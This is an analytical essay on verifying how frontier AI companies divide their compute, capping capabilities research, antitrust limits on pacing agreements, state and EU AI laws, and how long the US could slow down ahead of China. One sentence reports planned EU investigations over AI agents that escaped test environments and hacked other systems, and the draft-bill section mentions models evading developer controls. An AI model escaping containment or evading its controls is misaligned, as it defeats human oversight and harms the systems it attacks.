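Larsen and Dean turned the idea into a procedure in November. They published it quickly and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

The company first records every job on its chips, including the type of chip, the hours used and when the job ran. For a research job, it also records the owner, the code, the datasets, any agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents the job started. An auditor needs these links because a person may have launched only the first job in a long chain. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. For a customer's session, the company records the account, the model, the number of tokens and, unless the customer's contract forbids it, the transcript.

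Next, the company converts the hours into one unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. The conversion ratio can change the result considerably. Suppose a company uses 60,000 older chips for capabilities research and 40,000 newer ones to serve customers. If one newer chip counts as two older ones, capabilities research takes 43% of the compute. If it counts as three, the share is 33%. Both ratios could be defensible, since a newer chip may be twice as fast at training and three times as fast at answering customers. Larsen and Dean would require companies to publish their ratios, which would at least let outsiders redo the calculation.

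AI software and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering training data, training stronger models, and running models to help with any of this. Larsen and Dean count any job that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.

The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, including spare machines, machines under repair and new racks not yet in service. Counting idle chips in the total makes a percentage cap looser. If 7% of the chips are idle, a cap of 15% of all compute allows 16.1% of the compute in use. Unless the rule excludes idle chips from the total, a company could raise its allowance by buying chips and leaving them switched off.

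Larsen and Dean suggest publishing the results every two weeks, after a third-party auditor has verified them. The report would include the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random but weighted toward those that use more compute.

If all 30 sampled projects are genuine, a reader can be 95% confident that less than about 10% of the compute in that category is mislabelled. For a company that spends 11% of its compute on non-capabilities research, that is at most about one percentage point of its total compute. The calculation assumes that the descriptions are honest and that somebody competent reads them.

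Larsen and Dean also want penalties for misreporting. They would start by putting the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it into financial disclosures or place it under a dedicated regulation. A chief executive and board who are liable for a number have a strong reason to check it, though executives could still lie or be deceived by their staff. Anthropic, now a listed company, is already accountable to investors.

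### The example company before and after

Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an imaginary company that moves compute away from capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, with no effect on training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results feeding into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
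| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean give the capabilities total as 66% in one place and 64% in another. The larger figure seems to include the 2% of compute that serves customers but also feeds training. On the same basis, the total after the change is 20%, so the remaining 1% in the table is inferred from their figures. A rule would have to specify which total it limits. Under a 15% cap, a company with 14% in research and 2% in customer use that feeds training would comply only if the 2% were excluded.

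The second column shows a milder slowdown than the 15% cap they also propose. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share of the total rises from 21% to 52%, while the share for non-capabilities research nearly triples. The company could therefore earn more from its existing models during the slowdown, if enough customers wanted to buy the extra service.

### What Anthropic has published

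Anthropic has done part of this accounting. In its September measurements, it estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. The share is similar at Larsen and Dean's hypothetical company before the change. Non-capabilities work there takes 4% of all compute, and capabilities and non-capabilities research together take 68%, so non-capabilities work makes up 5.9% of research compute. After the change, it would make up 37%.

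The match may be partly a coincidence, because the definitions could differ. Larsen and Dean count a project that helps both safety and capabilities as capabilities work, but a company could easily call it safety. One week is also a short sample. A large training run that week would lower the safety share, even if the safety teams had as much compute as usual.

Anthropic also published a figure of 12%, but secondary accounts disagree about what it measures. PyTorchKR gives it as the share of AI-led research compute that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-led work. On PyTorchKR's reading, AI-led research devoted twice as large a share of its compute to safety as Anthropic's research did overall. On EconoTimes' reading, AI-led work used only 12% of research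 compute, although Claude led 26% of tasks in August. PyTorchKR's account is more detailed, but a standard report should make the two measures impossible to confuse.

Both figures describe how Anthropic divided its research compute, so they don't show how much compute it used to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates from reports in The Information that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. Research therefore took about 60% of the total, compared with 76% for the same two uses in Larsen and Dean's example. A 15% cap would still have been a severe cut for either company.

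If research still took about 60% of Anthropic's compute in July 2026, safety work used roughly 3.6% of the total. Lifland and colleagues have proposed a minimum of 25%.

Anthropic hasn't turned any of these figures into a limit. According to EconoTimes, it has mentioned reserving compute for safety or limiting what AI research agents may use. Anthropic expects the figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing, and it plans to have outside evaluators verify them. PyTorchKR says this requires publishing the category definitions and rerunning the classifier, the software that sorts the jobs, on random samples. The rerun would show whether Anthropic reported the classifier's results correctly. But if the classifier regularly misclassifies capabilities work as safety work, the rerun will repeat the error, so people also need to sort some of the jobs without seeing its results.

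### Research that serves both purposes

Training a model not to cheat on programming tests makes it both safer and a better programmer. Lifland and colleagues expect most research to mix safety and capabilities in this way, and think a regulator would struggle to separate the two because the company knows far more about its own work than the regulator does.

Counting every mixed project as capabilities work avoids that dispute, but it gives a company in a race a reason to cut mixed work first, because an hour of it uses as much of the cap as an hour of pure capabilities research. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that standards should reduce opportunities for gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risk. Larsen and Dean think the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't make large capability gains with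 compute outside the capabilities category. Meeting that condition helps with enforcement but doesn't protect the safety research that counts against the cap.

In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a minimum share of compute for published safety research, which would avoid most of the need to sort safety research from capabilities research. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for all of it and, by publishing the results, give the benefits to its competitors. However, researchers might avoid using the company's best code because publication would leak it, and the safety work could then be less relevant to real models. Lifland and colleagues would start the share at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities research, and raise it once the arrangement worked.

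Their forecasts assume that safety research using 25% of a company's compute advances capabilities as much as using another 5% directly on capabilities would, or about a fifth as much per unit of compute. A cap could therefore count only a fifth of the compute used by mixed projects, which would restrict safety work less than counting all of it. However, the fraction is a guess, and companies would argue for a lower one.

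### Customers whose work trains the next model

A company can save a customer's coding session and use it to train its next model, in which case the same chips have both served the customer and contributed to research. Larsen and Dean therefore want the records to show whether the company has trained on each session or on a paraphrase of it.

In their example, just under a tenth of the compute that serves customers also feeds into training before the change, and only about 2% does afterwards. The example therefore assumes that the company trains on a much smaller proportion of a much larger volume. If the proportion had stayed at a tenth, the capabilities total would be about 24% instead of 20%. A company may also decide to train on a session months later, when the report for that fortnight is already out, and it would then have to correct the old figures.

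Lifland and colleagues propose that companies agree not to train on any customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. This is simpler to check, but it would hurt companies that learn a lot from how people use their products.

Privacy makes the check harder because some business customers have contracts under which the AI company keeps no transcripts. The auditor can still see the account, the model and the number of tokens, and can check that a real business is paying a normal price. That is decent evidence that the customer is genuine, but it doesn't show what the customer asked the model to do. If the work was AI research that the company will later buy back, it belongs in the capabilities category.

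### Rented chips

Some frontier developers rely mainly on compute rented from cloud companies, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute each developer uses instead of how much it owns. A pacing rule should also count the compute a developer uses, because otherwise a company could avoid the rule by renting.

When a developer rents its chips, the auditor can also check the developer's records against the cloud company's own bills and usage records. The developer would need the cloud company's help to falsify both sets, and the cloud company would be risking its reputation for the developer's research. But the auditor needs legal access to the cloud company's records, and the bills may show only how long the developer used the chips.

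Deciding which chips count toward a developer's total is harder when another company runs the work. Cloud companies sell access to some developers' models on chips that the cloud companies control. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and a partner uses another 20 to serve the developer's models to customers. A 15% cap allows 15 units of capabilities research if the partner's chips don't count, and 18 if they do. The developer would therefore want to count the partner's chips, but would prefer not to count those of a contractor generating training data for it. A consistent rule would count both, because both companies are working on the developer's products.

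Larsen and Dean worry most about this outside compute and about capabilities work under the wrong label. They point out that both can arise without anyone intending to deceive. A team that can't get enough chips for a project may hire a supplier, or describe the project so that it fits a category that still has room. If many teams do this, the company's report becomes badly wrong even though no one has told a serious lie. Larsen and Dean therefore want the report to state explicitly that the company isn't doing either.

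### What the records give away

A complete job log would be among the most valuable documents a company owns, because it lists the code, data and models in use and shows which experiments the company thought worth running at scale. The public report contains much less. Its percentages don't reveal how many chips the company has, but a sudden rise in the share of computing power used for capabilities research could lead rivals to infer that a large training run had begun.

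Anthropic's dealings with METR suggest that companies will resist publishing even summaries. Some redactions in METR's November report were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. An auditor who disputes the label on a secret project could face the same difficulty, because explaining the dispute would reveal the project. Lifland treats publication as useful but not strictly necessary. A regulator could enforce a cap using a confidential report, but competitors would then have to trust the regulator.

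Technical methods might reduce how much the auditor has to see. Lifland and colleagues mention trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can certify what code they ran, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. They think a company would struggle to defeat these methods without physically tampering with its own machines. They consider the methods optional within one country, where embedded auditors and a government with legal powers should be enough.

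### A 6% error and a 15% cap

Larsen and Dean don't think the basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to find loopholes. They argue that with additional auditing measures, "we could limit error to ~6%", even under that pressure.

The summary of the estimate doesn't specify what the 6% is a share of. If it means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% for capabilities research might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If it means 6% of the reported amount, the true figure would be at most 15.9%. The first reading is more natural, because the disclosure gives every category as a share of the total, and it is also safer for anyone writing a rule.

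On the first reading, a regulator who wanted to be sure that capabilities research stayed below 15% would have to set the reported limit at 9%. The error matters more as the cap gets tighter. An error of six points is less than a tenth of the 64% that the example company uses before it slows down, but larger than a 5% cap.

Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Six per cent of that is about $600 million, more than the $433 million Anthropic spent in all of 2023.

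The cap would still be useful with an error of this size, because cutting capabilities research from 64% of compute to 21% is a reduction of two thirds. If the pace of research varies with the square root of its compute, as in Gan's model, a company at 21% would move about 18% faster than one at 15%. That difference could matter a great deal to an honest competitor, but much less to someone who mainly wants the whole industry to slow down.

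Honest mistakes in 26 fortnightly reports would partly cancel out over a year, because some would be too high and others too low. A cheating company would understate its capabilities research every time, so its errors would add up.

### Whether every pacing rule needs this

Lifland describes VCAD as required for nearly all restrictions on research, but in places he calls it "at least highly desirable" instead. He rates his overall confidence as medium. The weaker claim seems more accurate, because the restrictions differ in how much an auditor has to know.

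| Rule | What the auditor must know about the chips | Which jobs somebody must sort |
|---|---|---|
| No release before a checkpoint | Almost nothing, since anyone can see a release | None |
| Delay to a pretraining run | Whether any large group of chips is running one | Large jobs |
| Waiting period for a new model | Where copies of the model are running, and for what purpose | Jobs that use the new model |
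| Required monitoring of agents | Whether every agent's work passes through the monitor | None |
| Cap on capabilities research | What every chip is doing | All jobs |

Most of these rules need a list of the company's chips and a record of the jobs run on them. Only the cap needs someone to decide whether each job counts as capabilities research, which is the most contested part of VCAD. A government could require the list and the records now and wait to settle how jobs are classified until it wanted a cap.

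Lifland is right that a fairly small amount of unmonitored compute could defeat a rule delaying a pretraining run. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take about 70 million hours on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent on compute in a quarter. Four such runs would fit within a 6% error in accounting for that spending. However, finishing one run in a month would take nearly 100,000 chips working together. An auditor who watched only the largest groups of chips would have a good chance of noticing it, without sorting through thousands of small experiments.

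Even perfect accounting of a company's chips would not be enough to verify a waiting period, because its researchers could use a rival's newly released model over the internet, and that work would run on the rival's chips. Lifland says an auditor must rule this out, but the evidence would come from purchases and staff accounts rather than chip records. However, an auditor who controls access to the company's own new model may learn most of what the rule requires without seeing the company's other computing jobs.

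The AI Futures Project's own August proposals also count against treating VCAD as a precondition. Lifland and colleagues thought the US government could, with almost no preparation, require companies to slow down. Their simplest rule would require a company to use all its compute to serve customers, so nobody would have to separate safety work from capabilities work. The company could still collect data for later training, however, and its staff could keep making models cheaper to run. They also thought that if penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how a company used its compute.

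That could work well for a regulator, who can question employees under oath. A rival company can't, and it would have to decide whether to slow its own development partly on the evidence that nobody had complained.

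## Holding competing companies to the same stages

A company that waits before building its next model may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't, and it can't see whether its rivals are waiting too. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement now signed by 1,386 people, says that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

The difficulty of holding companies to the same stages depends on what they want. Suppose two equal companies score the possible outcomes, using invented numbers. Each gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both race, and a company that waits while its rival races gets 0. If a company gets 4 for racing alone, each does better by racing whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the companies usually describe. Better information can't solve it, because a company that knew its rival was waiting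 would still race. To make waiting the better choice, somebody has to impose a penalty of more than one point for racing.

Now suppose executives fear a catastrophe so much that racing alone is worth only 2. Each company would then rather wait if it trusts the other to wait too. If the rival waits with probability p, waiting is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so waiting is better once p is above one half. A credible auditor's report could raise p that far, but this gets harder with more competitors. If a company has five rivals and waiting is better than racing only when all five wait, each must be about 87% likely to wait before the chance that all five do so reaches one half.

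OpenAI's leaders talk as if they greatly fear a catastrophe. Constantin quotes them saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. But the companies' spending on compute looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by racing ahead whatever the others do.

### Pausing alone

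The blogger Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) started a long argument about this at the end of October. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", his name for the view that a safety-minded company must stop regardless of what its rivals do, and that its employees should resign. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause that he hopes would last decades. In his fallback, Plan C, the companies most concerned about alignment would stay ahead for now, then pause together just before superintelligence and use up their lead on alignment research. Pausing as late as possible would let them work with AIs on the brink of superintelligence, while a company that stops today would have no lead left to use by then.

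Suppose two safety-minded companies, A and B, are three months and two months ahead of a careless competitor. If A wants to stay ahead of B, it can pause for less than one month. If A and B pause together, they can both stop for almost two months and stay ahead of the competitor. An agreement between the leaders therefore roughly doubles the time available, even if the competitor doesn't take part.

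Real leads may be too short for this. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the forum writer CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use when it needs it. Anthropic announced its six-week delay the next day, so either its lead was longer than CA23 expected or it expected to lose little ground because most of its research was continuing. If CA23 is right, Plan C would allow very little extra alignment research even if everyone carried it out perfectly.

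In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues that a pause by the leading companies would let others catch up, and that companies without a lead would take bigger risks. He argues that a company needs a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the sponsor. The argument is plausible, but a company could use it to justify staying ahead indefinitely without taking the precautions.

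In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacked the weakest form of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped capabilities research, which could mean only its frontier training runs or also its small experiments. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else, and moves its researchers to alignment and products. If others don't follow, it resumes training.

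This answers much of Alexander's objection. If a company with a three-month lead pauses for two months and its rivals don't respond, it still has a month left for Plan C. It has also learned how its rivals react to a pause, which it couldn't have learned by racing them.

Irving doubts that companies would agree more readily to a conditional promise than to a limited pause, even though a company making the promise would carry on and stop only if its rivals did. They would be promising to act on ambiguous evidence about other companies' intentions, which companies rarely do. If a rival stopped pretraining but expanded its reinforcement learning, for instance, somebody would have to decide whether that counted as a pause, with billions of dollars depending on the answer. A company that takes a limited pause must also judge, at the end, whether anyone followed, but it can set a date on which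 it resumes unless it has clear evidence that others have stopped.

Anthropic's delay resembles a small version of Irving's proposal. By early December the delay had been public for less than a week, so it was too early to tell whether it would influence anyone.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that people should prepare for the failure of a global pause. He disputes that calls to stop generally damage those preparations, and thinks reasonable ones would probably help with both plans. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more critical in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks Plan C is in practice the same as openly nationalist plans to win the race, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to get there before the bad guys.

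*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply from Alexander that narrows the disagreement. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies work out among themselves, though he accepts that they might fail. Most people in this argument would therefore welcome an agreement, and they differ mainly over what a company should do without one. Irving's limited pause seems the better first move, because a company can use it to test whether an agreement is possible and can choose in advance how much to give up.

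### Agreements between companies and antitrust law

Alexander's second choice requires an agreement between competitors, which is legally risky. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, regardless of any benefits. An agreement to delay better models could look like a limit on output, since customers would be left with worse products for longer. Customers who lost money could sue for three times their losses, and executives can go to prison for the most serious offences.

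The companies would presumably reply that they were protecting the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, in a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so engineers who thought competition was dangerous had to make that argument to Congress.

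A 1969 case is closer to AI because it concerned research. The Justice Department sued the large US carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. Unlike their agreement, which delayed a technology that protected people, a pacing agreement would delay one that might harm them. A judge might give weight to this difference, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on it.

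The legal risk depends on what the companies do together. Courts protect joint lobbying for a law, and companies can usually develop common safety tests or warn one another about dangers. A company that pauses alone has made no agreement. But if it publicly offers to stop when its rivals stop, a regulator could treat the offer as an invitation to collude. Irving's limited pause therefore probably carries less legal risk than a conditional promise, as long as the company decides by itself.

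Amodei considers government support necessary for some coordination. One form is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says it doesn't intend to challenge a plan, though customers and state attorneys general could still sue. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those that keep to them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. For AI, officials would have to argue that slower development serves national defence, which would be controversial, though not absurd.

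Congress could exempt pacing agreements from antitrust law or require every company to slow down. If the law sets the pace, the companies don't need to agree on anything. A law can also penalize companies that don't comply, which is needed to overcome the prisoner's dilemma.

### What existing rules require

The laws in force or about to take effect don't require a company to pass a safety test before it trains its next model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers, and send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

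In effect, SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable, so a company can reduce its legal obligations by promising less. The month after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. There is no sign that SB 53 was the reason, but the law would allow any company to do the same if it published and justified the change.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million. Anthropic spends that much on compute in about 13 minutes, going by Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2026. The fine alone won't deter a company, though bad publicity might.

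Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no state had required before, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A developer that releases a model every four months would release three between audits. The audits could show whether the company generally follows its framework, but most models would be in use before an auditor reported on them.

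Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission intervene, but doesn't require developers to get its approval for each model.

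It is unclear how far this power reaches into research. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, over agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market but couldn't stop a company from training it or using it internally.

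The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start a month before there is a common standard to audit against. The Accord has no fines, though the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception.

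| Rule | Does it create a checkpoint? | Does it reach training and internal use? | Who verifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but the Commission can restrict a model's access to the market | Disputed, because of the research exemption | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | No | Partly, through the company's framework and its reports on internal use | Mostly the company; the attorney general enforces |
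| New York RAISE Act | No | Partly, through the company's framework | Mostly the company; the state enforces |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Partly, through the company's framework | Independent auditors, yearly from 2028 |
| White House Accord | No | Depends on the standards due in January | Outside auditors that the companies hire |

These rules would still help a pacing scheme. When a company publishes a framework and has an outside auditor, some of its promises can already be checked, so its rivals will think it more likely to keep them. But the state laws' compute threshold excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the legislatures may have to revise it before adding stronger rules.

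### The power to block a model

A checkpoint also requires somebody with the power to block a model. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed giving the government this power. Qualified outsiders would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model if these risks were unacceptable, subject to protections against political favouritism.

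The draft bill that Anthropic was privately showing to members of Congress that autumn set a much harder test. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), summarising Politico's account, says the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk to it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) adds that a judge in Washington would decide whether to block a model.

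| | Amodei's June essay | October draft bill | Amodei's November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Unacceptable risk | Foreseeable and imminent risk of a large disaster | Unacceptable risk |
| What the government could stop | Deployment | Release or use | Training, internal use or release |
| Who decides | The government, after an outside assessment | A judge, at the government's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |

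Anthropic said the draft represented the proposals it had made in June, but as reported it differs from them on an important point, the burden of proof. An airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it, so the manufacturer has to prove that it is safe. Under the draft, a company could release its model unless the government proved that disaster was close. The reported list of dangers (a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls) also omits automated research, the danger that matters most for pacing.

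The word "imminent" is a particular problem for staged pacing, which aims to stop a developer before the danger is close. A model that could help build a dangerous successor within six months might never count as an imminent danger. A judge would also have to decide how likely the harm must be. A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths means 100 expected deaths, but a judge might reasonably find that such an unlikely harm isn't imminent.

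Safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim argues that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model, and could leave Congress with little interest in passing anything stronger. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

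Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's November essay went further than both earlier versions by including training and internal use. In it, Amodei also supports letting states pass stricter laws, which is hard to reconcile with the October draft. The essay is better evidence of what he wants the public to support than of what Anthropic is prepared to lobby for, which the next draft bill will show more clearly.

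Even a well-written power to block would lead to the contested judgement calls Lifland expects. METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about an early warning threshold when nothing depended on the result. If a model worth billions of dollars were at stake, the company would hire its own experts, and the government might favour a company it liked.

An agency can act faster than a court and develop expertise, but politicians can pressure it more easily. The law could let the agency hold a model for, say, 30 days on its own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The model would stay out of use while the lawyers argued, and the company would lose a month if the agency was wrong.

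### The lawsuit against the frontier companies

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, seeking to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They rely on an existing law, California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the groups call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. By 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

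Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its case from the companies' own warnings. It cites Amodei's estimate of roughly a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs allege that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems.

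Unlike a voluntary pause, a court order would bind all five companies at once without an agreement between them. But a private plaintiff under this law generally has to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it complains about, which is difficult when the main harm is a future catastrophe. Even if the plaintiffs won, the judge would have to define frontier development, appoint someone to check compliance and decide when work could resume. That amounts to writing most of a pacing rule, which a court is badly placed to do.

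The suit may also discourage honesty about risk. Lawyers will advise executives to stop publishing their estimates of catastrophic risk if those estimates become evidence against their companies. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting risk assessments that a company gives to a regulator, while leaving the company liable for what its models do.

### Whether pacing protects the leaders

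The companies that would have to follow a pacing rule are also helping to write it. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court could enforce, but warns that companies drafting their own rules tend to set standards they can meet.

A rule's fixed costs can protect large companies. If auditors, evaluators and better security cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue pays 0.04% of its revenue, and a company with $500 million pays 4%. The RAISE Act's revenue threshold deals with this fairly well by exempting smaller companies, but a small company with a very efficient training method could then build a dangerous model without being covered.

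Where a capability limit is set affects which company it holds back. Suppose one company passed a certain level in November and a rival will reach it in February. A limit at that level, taking effect in January, makes the rival prove its model is safe while the leader goes on selling a similar one. If the limit is above both companies' current levels, the leader reaches it first and the rival can catch up while the leader waits. The design of a compute cap also affects competition. A cap at 15% of each company's compute lets the largest company do the most research, while a cap at the same number of chips for every company would remove most of that advantage.

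Decker's argument implies that some protection for the leading companies is desirable, because a company under less pressure can be more careful. That could be true of a company that wants to be careful, but it isn't a reason to let the company choose the limit. A regulator could get the same effect by slowing every company.

The October draft suggests that a rule too weak to restrict the leaders is a more immediate danger than one too strict for newcomers. The draft's critics complained that the government could hardly ever use the power to block. Hashim took this to mean that business interests had won out over safety, though a company that sincerely feared political interference might also have asked for a narrow power and a judge.

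A legislature can guard against both kinds of favouritism by having people with no stake in the companies set the limits, and by applying those limits to existing models. If the limits covered only new models, a company that finished training the day before they took effect would keep an unrestricted model while its competitors waited.

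## Verifying stages across borders

A US law could hold every American company to the same limits and still leave Chinese companies free to carry on. That matters less the further behind they are, because a country that is ahead can slow down for a while before anyone overtakes it.

### How long one country could pace alone

Amodei puts the American lead at six to twelve months at most. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* estimates that China's best models lag "by several months or more". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei saying that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead", since Chinese projects that weren't pacing would otherwise pull ahead. On that view, the US could stop for a year at most.

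Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that a lead in AI means little unless someone specifies which ability it concerns. One country might have the better model while the other has more AI in its factories and weapons. A bigger lead also isn't automatically safer, even for the country that has it. Bauschard warns that a very large American lead could tempt China to move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development while it still can.

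In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the lead in months is the wrong thing to protect. The US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Parrack thinks China would need years to close that gap. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, almost the same figure that the square-root rule in Gan's model gives. The American company could therefore match its counterpart's pace with less than a third of the research compute it would otherwise use, and use the rest for safety and security.

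The same advantage applies to using AI. If China put half its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have 17 times as much left over (8.5 units to China's 0.5). Parrack also doubts that pacing slows development much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026, and a steadier company might have avoided some of these setbacks.

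Parrack doesn't convert this into a length of time, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose the US lead is six months and the leading American company has 12.5% of the world's AI compute, the middle of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI. The company obeys a 15% cap on capabilities research, while its Chinese rival uses 64% of its compute for research. The US as a whole has three quarters of the world's compute.

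| American policy | Chinese rival | American pace relative to the rival's | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | Any | 0 | 6 months |
| 15% cap | One company with 1/3.5 of the American company's compute | 0.9 | About 5 years |
| 15% cap | A national project with all of China's compute, at 9 to 1 | 0.6 | About 15 months |
| 15% cap | The same project, at 5 to 1 | 0.44 | About 11 months |

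The calculation ignores copying and assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same rate. It supports Parrack's main point, that a country with more compute can slow down for much longer than the number of months it is ahead. But the estimate falls from five years to little more than one if China combines its companies' chips.

Parrack considers that possibility as one of three objections. The objection is serious because RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains China's competitive models the same way, saying that China has limited total compute but can concentrate enough of it on a few priority projects. The US could respond by loosening the cap or letting its own companies share chips, though sharing would raise the same antitrust problems as any agreement between competitors.

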